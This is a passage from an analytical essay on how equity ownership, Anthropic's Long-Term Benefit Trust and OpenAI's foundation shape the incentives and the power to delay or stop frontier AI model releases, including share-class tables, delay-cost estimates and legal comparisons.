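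Many of those employees presumably own shares, so their wealth has not stopped them from worrying or from talking to a reporter, but the article doesn't give the amount of equity any of them held. It also doesn't show how common such fears are. Two dozen people would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's staff alone, and some of the sources may not have worked at either company. Worried people are also more likely to talk to reporters.

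OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Some insiders favor keeping the strongest models internal and selling products built with them, which could still earn the companies a lot of money.

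Anthropic's IPO exposed a related split among the company's former allies. On November 19, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was still trying to show that careful development could succeed commercially.

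Former employees and others close to Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture. Owning shares may have made some staff less willing to slow down, but the company's growth could also explain the struggle. Anthropic began as a small group, mostly from the AI safety community, and now has more than 5,000 employees, many of whom may have joined for ordinary career reasons. The company and its critics also disagree about strategy, and that disagreement need not come from owning shares. Anthropic thinks a careful developer should stay at the frontier, while many of the protesters think that doing so makes the race more dangerous.

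### The cases nobody hears about

These events are evidence against the idea that equity simply buys silence. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, Coxon left before his first shares vested, and OpenAI delayed valuable work. Kokotajlo now gives talks to people who still work at AI companies. He described continuous internal debate about whether to stop and whether they were "the good guys" in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, a September article by Mills.

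Public cases can't show how often people stay quiet. If ten employees speak out in a year, they might be ten of the twelve who saw a serious problem, or ten of a thousand. Equity could have silenced at most two people in the first case, but hundreds in the second.

People who leave also differ from those who stay and approve the next model. Those who leave may be more frightened of AI, less interested in money, richer or more confident of finding other work. Kokotajlo refused to stay silent for $1.7 million, but a colleague with children, a mortgage and milder doubts might accept the same sum.

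An anonymous survey matched to shareholdings would help. A university could ask staff whether they had kept quiet about a safety concern in the past year, and the company could supply only a broad band for each person's unsold equity. Staff might still fear that the company would identify them, but a method called randomized response could reassure them. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether any one "yes" is an admission. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 10 come from the half who got tails, so about 20% of staff had kept quiet.

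The coin tosses make the results less precise. With 1,000 staff with large holdings and 1,000 with small holdings, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points between the two groups. If it asked the question directly and everyone answered honestly, it could detect a gap of about five points. Anthropic is probably large enough for such a survey, but its few dozen most important evaluators would be too few to study separately.

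Even a large gap wouldn't prove that shares had caused the silence, because employees with more equity tend to be more senior and may see more problems to keep quiet about. Researchers could partly avoid this by studying dates the company sets in advance, as Edmans and colleagues did with executives. If staff often wait for their shares before leaving, resignations should cluster just after vesting dates. If they delay complaints to protect the share price, reports through the anonymous channels that SB 53 requires should increase after a lock-up expires. Anthropic could count its reports for the months before and after December 15 without naming anyone who made them.

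## Can trustees and directors without shares restrain a company?

An employee who reports a danger needs someone above her who will act on the report. If everyone with the power to stop a release owns shares, protecting her judgment from the influence of the share price may achieve little. Anthropic addresses this by letting trustees who own no shares elect most of its board. The trustees have no direct interest in the share price, but the people who run the company and the people who can overrule the trustees do.

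### Who votes on what at Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023 and has five seats. Its trustees hold a single share, which they use to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. That share belongs to one of the company's five classes of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
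|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

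If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to take over when enough of them have left.

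Anthropic's trust has a thin majority on the board, with the right to choose four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a blogger called loops, described the board in early October, when one of the trust's seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so his side could win a vote that split along those lines. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, but the trust was also short of members, with three in August and four by late October.

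Anthropic's proposed IPO charter also attaches extra approval requirements to one of the trust's seats (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). If the trustees need someone else's agreement to fill that seat, they can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors.

The directors whom the trust elects may own shares. Anthropic's lock-up terms mention shares belonging to directors who aren't founders, which suggests that at least some have a stake. Barring trustees from owning shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest from the board that supervises the chief executive.

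### How the trustees are paid

Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. However, Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares. The figure comes from one unnamed person, and the article doesn't identify who pays. The trust's share earns no dividends, so the money presumably comes from Anthropic.

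Paying trustees without giving them shares is close to the cash pay that some people want for evaluators, and it has the same weakness. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. The serving trustees appoint their successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). The three lawyers helped to design the trust.

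Suppose a trustee earns $300,000 a year and hopes to serve for three more years. If opposing the chief executive lowers her chance of staying by 20 percentage points, doing so costs her $180,000 on average. That is more than the $120,000 the evaluator in the earlier example would lose on her shares. The risk may be much smaller in practice, because the other trustees can ignore the chief executive's opinion and eminent people can earn money elsewhere. A non-renewable five-year term would remove most of this risk.

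A job at Anthropic could be worth far more than the fee, because senior jobs at AI companies usually come with equity. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect affected his work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to make the same move has a reason to stay on good terms with management. If trustees were banned from taking such a job for two years after leaving the trust, Anthropic would lose a few good candidates, but the trustees' independence would be much more credible.

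### How people with shares can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to undo it by changing the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe to protect stockholders against the trustees, and explained that the required majority would grow over time.

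The IPO changed who holds those votes. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that a new class of employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Class E and Class F shares carry no claim on profits, but nearly everyone who votes them also owns ordinary equity.

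If the trustees insisted on a long delay that lowered the share price by 10% from the $83 offer price, the founders would together lose about $14 billion, and employees' options and other awards would lose about $24 billion. The founders and employees would then decide whether to keep the trust's powers unchanged. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse a decision by directors without shares in 2023, but Anthropic's staff could help to reverse one by voting.

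Employees could also protect the trustees. If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust, staff who agreed with a delay could keep the delay in place. Many Anthropic employees joined because of its safety mission, but voting for a delay that hurts only their own company would be harder than signing the July letter about an industry-wide slowdown.

An override does have a sensible purpose, since trustees can be incompetent or hold strange views about what benefits humanity. A waiting period might serve that purpose with less risk to safety. If an override took effect six months after the vote, and any pause stayed in force until then, owners could still remove bad trustees but couldn't do so to avoid delaying a launch.

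### Who can enforce the trust

A trust normally has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal and has no particular beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. According to Sharma, the trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share have that right.

Outside shareholders can sue only if they control at least 10% of the voting shares, not counting the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. They must have held that stake continuously for a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares. If three-quarters of them carry votes, 10% would be about 1.27 billion shares, worth $105 billion at the offer price. An investor who had bought the entire November offering would hold less than that.

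Delaware law also lets shareholders sue a listed public benefit corporation over how its directors balance profit against the public interest, if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Only shareholders can bring such a case. People who own no shares but whom a dangerous model might harm cannot enforce the balancing duty or the trust.

### How Anthropic decides on a release

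Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Based on the findings, the company can delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A board committee helps oversee safety and security.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. They don't need the trustees' approval. Both are co-founders, and each owns shares worth about $20 billion.

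The trustees' consent is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds relatively little to the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. A veto is sensible here because a company in a race can nearly always argue that its competitors are just as dangerous. However, if executives judge whether a report relies heavily on that argument, they can avoid needing the trustees' consent by resting the case mainly on their own safeguards.

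For every other release, the trustees have to work through the board. The company's founding documents, as loops reads them, give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but leave the blocking to the trust's directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before the IPO", 2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* story, instead credits the trust itself with the power to block important decisions. To stop a release through the board, the trustees would need to learn of the danger, agree among themselves, persuade their directors or replace them, and have the board instruct or dismiss the chief executive. These steps could take weeks, while a release can happen in a day. The trust is therefore better suited to replacing a reckless chief executive than to stopping a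 particular model.

The trustees also have to find out about the danger first. They can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. The four trustees in late October were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None was mainly an AI safety researcher, though the original five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organization. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

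Such trustees may be better at standing up to a chief executive than at interpreting a test result. They could hire a few technical staff of their own who hold no Anthropic shares and whom Anthropic can't dismiss. Otherwise they will learn about each model mostly from people whose wealth depends on releasing it.

### What a 90-day delay would cost

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes asking a company's finance chief to model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The model would cover continuing computing bills, promises to customers, cash, forecasts given to investors and staff pay. He also wants boards to specify in advance who can impose a pause, what would end it and what happens to managers who ignore it. An executive who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release.

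The financial effect of a delay can be roughly estimated for Anthropic. It had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, and about $131 billion on hand before the IPO, by Mowshowitz's account. Suppose a delay cost it 25% of one quarter's revenue and did not reduce its expenses. An operating profit of about $1.8 billion would become a loss of about $2.4 billion, less than 2% of its cash. Even with no revenue for 90 days, it would lose about $15 billion and still have well over $100 billion.

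So Anthropic could easily afford to wait. A much longer pause would be harder to afford, because the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Some of its funding may also depend on sales. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

If the delay lowered the share price by 10%, founders and staff would together lose about $38 billion on paper, some 16 times the company's operating loss. These personal losses would be the main source of pressure against a pause, and a board that budgets only for the company's bills would overlook them.

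Anthropic could relieve part of that pressure by calculating bonuses during a safety delay as though the launch had happened on time, and by letting staff who were about to sell shares do so later without losing their place in a sales schedule. It can't realistically compensate thousands of people for a fall in the share price. If their equity is the obstacle, Anthropic has to act earlier, by giving those who decide smaller equity grants or paying them in cash.

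### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

At OpenAI, a charity has the role that a trust has at Anthropic. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. At the time of the restructuring, the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. Most of the other directors sat on both.

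| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Body without personal shares | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Power over a single release | Approval only when the case rests heavily on other companies' risks | Its safety committee can stop any release |
| The body's own interest in the share price | None | Equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 |
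| Public officials with a role | None in the trust's own enforcement terms | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

On paper, OpenAI's committee has the more useful power, because it can stop a model directly, without first replacing directors. OpenAI also agreed with the two attorneys general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. A public official can object if the directors don't keep to that agreement.

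The OpenAI foundation's wealth weakens its oversight of the company, because a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the foundation about $17 billion. People who sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company have to weigh that loss when they supervise the business. Anthropic's trustees control a share with no monetary value, so they have no comparable reason to want the company's value to be high.

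Directors' pay is harder to compare. The OpenAI Foundation must report on its tax returns what each of its directors received from it and from related organizations, but the returns appear many months after the year they cover. OpenAI has no prospectus that would show current pay and shareholdings. It should publish both for anyone who can stop a release, and Anthropic should do the same for its trustees.

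### What the law calls an independent director

A director can be legally independent and still have a large financial stake in the company. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director generally can't count as independent after receiving more than $120,000 from the company within a year, but pay for serving on the board is exempt, and owning shares doesn't by itself disqualify a director. Similarly, under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board balances profit against the public interest. These rules make sense if a director's job is to protect shareholders from managers, but they do little to protect people outside the company.

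Even the looser Nasdaq standard applies only partly to Anthropic. The founders' vote makes it a "controlled company", which exempts it from the requirement that most directors be independent.

A judge can find that directors who are called independent are not, as happened in the lawsuit over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla. In 2018, Tesla's board granted Musk options that could be worth almost $56 billion. A shareholder sued, and in January 2024 the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick cancelled the award. She found that Musk had effectively controlled the process and that most of the directors who approved it depended on him through friendship, business or money. Robyn Denholm, who later chaired the board, had made about $280 million by selling equity she received as a director. She called that wealth life-changing, and the judge counted it against her independence.

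Denholm had no financial interest in paying Musk more. Her conflict came from how much her own board seat was worth to her, and a trustee paid a cash fee could have the same conflict. Anthropic's trustees have far less at stake than she did, since a trustee earning $300,000 a year would need more than 900 years to earn $280 million. In a separate case, Tesla's directors agreed in 2023 to return pay worth about $735 million to settle claims that they had overpaid themselves.

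In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award. It ruled that cancelling the whole award was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and it awarded the shareholder one dollar in damages. The court did not declare the directors independent. Its ruling came more than seven years after the grant. Courts may discourage boards from neglecting their duties, but they are far too slow to stop an AI release.

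### Too strong or too weak

Critics disagree about what is wrong with guardians like Anthropic's trustees. The law scholar Jesse Fried worries that nobody can hold them to account. He discussed with Fortune (2026) the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept control of the brand's social mission after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. When the brand decided in 2021 to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold pension fund investments in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Fried said such guardians could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever. He saw the same design at OpenAI before its restructuring.

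*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes nearly the opposite complaint. When the trust agreement was still secret, it argued that stockholders could apparently overrule the trustees and that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic has since published the agreement with its IPO filing. That answers the complaint about secrecy, but the agreement confirms that stockholders can overrule the trust.

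Both objections describe real dangers, and fixing one tends to worsen the other. Guardians with only a formal right can also lose to owners who control the money, staff and assets. Even the Ben & Jerry's board was weaker than Fried's description suggests. In 2022, Unilever got around the board's decision by selling the Israeli business to a local company.

Defenders of the trust can point out that it is young and that a quiet success would leave little public evidence. For example, executives who know that the trust can change the board may drop a risky plan before it comes to a vote. Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events rather than intervene in everyday commercial decisions. Trustees also often attend board meetings and give advice on safety.

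A public benefit corporation also gives directors more freedom to protect the public. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's board, which would have breached its duties by refusing Musk's very high offer just because it thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But this freedom helps only if directors want to use it, and the trust's job is to choose directors who do.

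### What would count as a test

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the "real test" comes when the public benefit becomes costly. To meet that test, the trustees or their directors would have to demand a delay that management opposed and that was costly enough to threaten a revenue target or the share price. A pause that the chief executive already wants doesn't qualify, even if it is expensive.

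A vote to stop a release would also have to last. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023 and had to reinstate him within a week, so such a vote would show little until the founders and staff had had a chance to reverse it. A year later, outsiders could check whether the trustees who had opposed management still held their seats and whether Anthropic had changed the trust's powers.

Smaller events would provide weaker evidence sooner. The trustees could reject a risk report whose argument relies on other companies' risks, or elect a director the founders had openly opposed. Anthropic could publish how many risk reports it sent to the trust for approval and how many the trustees sent back. If every report passed without changes, the models might all have been safe enough, or the trustees might have been too deferential. The trustees' written reasons for a few approvals would help outsiders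 tell which was more likely.
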